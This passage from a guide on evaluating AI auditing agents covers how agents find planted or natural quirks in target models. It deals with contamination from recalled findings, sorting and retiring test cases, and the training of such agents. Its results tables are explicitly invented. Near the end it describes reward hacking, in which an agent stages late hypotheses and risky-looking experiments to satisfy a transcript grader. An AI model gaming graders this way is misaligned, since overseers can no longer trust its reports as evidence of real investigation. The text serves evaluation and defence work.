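Both arguments are right about different uses of the score. The evaluator should decide what the score is for before running the test:

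| Purpose of the test | What the agent may use | How to treat recall |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a well-known model | The model's name, the web and its memory | Full credit if the agent confirms the quirk on the target |
| Check published claims | The published finding, supplied to every agent | No credit for repeating it, full credit for evidence that confirms or corrects it |
| Predict performance on undocumented models | Masked targets, no web access | Leave recalled cases out of the main score |
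| Compare agents with different cutoffs | The same conditions for all agents | Use only cases that none of them recalled |

For the last two purposes, leaving a case out is fairer than marking it as a failure, because the test can't show whether an agent that recalled a quirk would otherwise have found it by experiment.

### Twenty cases in three groups

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on 20 natural cases and sorts them by how likely the agent is to have recalled the finding. A case is *recalled* if, in the closed-book probe, the agent named the quirk clearly more often than an older comparison model did, or gave a detail it could hardly have guessed. A case is *not recalled* if the probe found nothing and the case is either withheld or first became public after the agent's release. All other cases are *possibly recalled*. The evaluator sorts the cases before seeing any results, so that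 the agent's success on a case can't influence how it is sorted.

In these invented results, "beyond the finding" means that the evaluator told the agent the published quirk in a separate session and asked something the literature doesn't answer:

| Group | Cases | Found the quirk | 95% interval | Answered beyond the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 8 | 7 (88%) | 53% to 98% | 3 (38%) |
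| Possibly recalled | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23% to 88% | 1 (20%) |
| Not recalled | 7 | 2 (29%) | 8% to 64% | 2 (29%) |
| All cases | 20 | 12 (60%) | 39% to 78% | 6 (30%) |

The pooled score of 60% would be a poor forecast of how many quirks the agent would find in a new model, even with hundreds of cases, because it depends on how many famous quirks the evaluator happened to include. The agent scored 29% on the cases it didn't recall, which suggests a lower rate for a new model. That estimate is very uncertain, because there were only seven such cases and they may have been harder than the others.

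A newer agent makes the problem worse. Suppose its training data covers more of the write-ups, so that it recalls 14 of the same 20 quirks, possibly recalls 3 and doesn't recall the other 3. If it succeeds at exactly the same rate within each group, its expected pooled score is:

(14 × 0.875 + 3 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.286) / 20 ≈ 0.75

The score rises from 60% to about 75%, although the new agent is no better at finding quirks it hasn't read about.

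In the last column, the agent does about as well on recalled cases as on the others, which suggests that all 20 cases are still informative for that score. The evaluator should publish this column separately, because adding the two scores together would hide the difference again. The evaluator should also report the rate of false reports on control targets beside each group's score.

### Testing new agents and retiring cases

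When a new agent arrives, the evaluator should:

1. *Sort the cases again.* Repeat the closed-book probe and compare each first public date with the new agent's release date. The groups belong to an agent, so old labels don't carry over.
2. *Compare agents on shared cases.* Use only those that neither agent recalled. In the example, at most three cases remain, which is too few to rank the agents, so the evaluator needs new ones.
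3. *Keep the target and grader fixed.* Use the same downloaded copy of the target. If the grading model has changed, grade the old agent's stored reports again.

The evaluator should write down in advance the rules for removing a case from the main score. It makes sense to retire a case when current agents from several developers name the quirk in the closed-book probe, when its private rubric or transcripts leak, or when the target is no longer available in its original form. If the answer key turns out to be wrong, the evaluator can correct it and regrade the reports instead of dropping the case.

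A case that every agent solves without recall is still valid but no longer helps compare them. Removing only the easy cases makes later scores look worse, so the evaluator should announce each removal and recalculate older scores without that case. Removed cases can still be used to check that the closed-book probe can detect recall, and to ask questions that go beyond the published finding.

### Using the cases for training

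Developers may also want to use natural cases to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on matching the published quirk, an agent that correctly recalls the quirk earns the same reward as one that rediscovers it.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a case. In four it recalls the quirk and earns a reward of 1 each time. In the other four it investigates, succeeds once and earns an average of 0.25. The average over the eight attempts is 0.625. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with this average, so they would reinforce the recall attempts by 0.375 each and discourage the investigations by the same amount on average. Recall also usually takes fewer steps, so a penalty for long runs would favor it further.

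Training an agent on a case can also teach it the answer through the rewards, even if it had never read about the quirk. After that, a correct report no longer shows that the agent investigated, so the evaluator should retire the case for that agent, for models built from it and for models trained on its transcripts.

Rewarding good transcripts doesn't solve this. An agent can learn to state its hypothesis late and add an experiment that looks risky, because those are the features the grader checks. That would also make the transcript less useful as evidence in later tests.

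Model organisms are better suited to training than natural cases, since a developer can produce many with different quirks and triggers. The set should include models without a planted quirk, so that an agent also loses reward for false reports. If a developer trains on natural cases, the reward could depend on how well the agent predicts the target model's behaviour on inputs that change with every attempt. The agent might still memorise how that target behaves, so the developer has to test it on other models. Developers should also publish which cases they trained on, because an outside evaluator can't reliably tell from the agent's answers.
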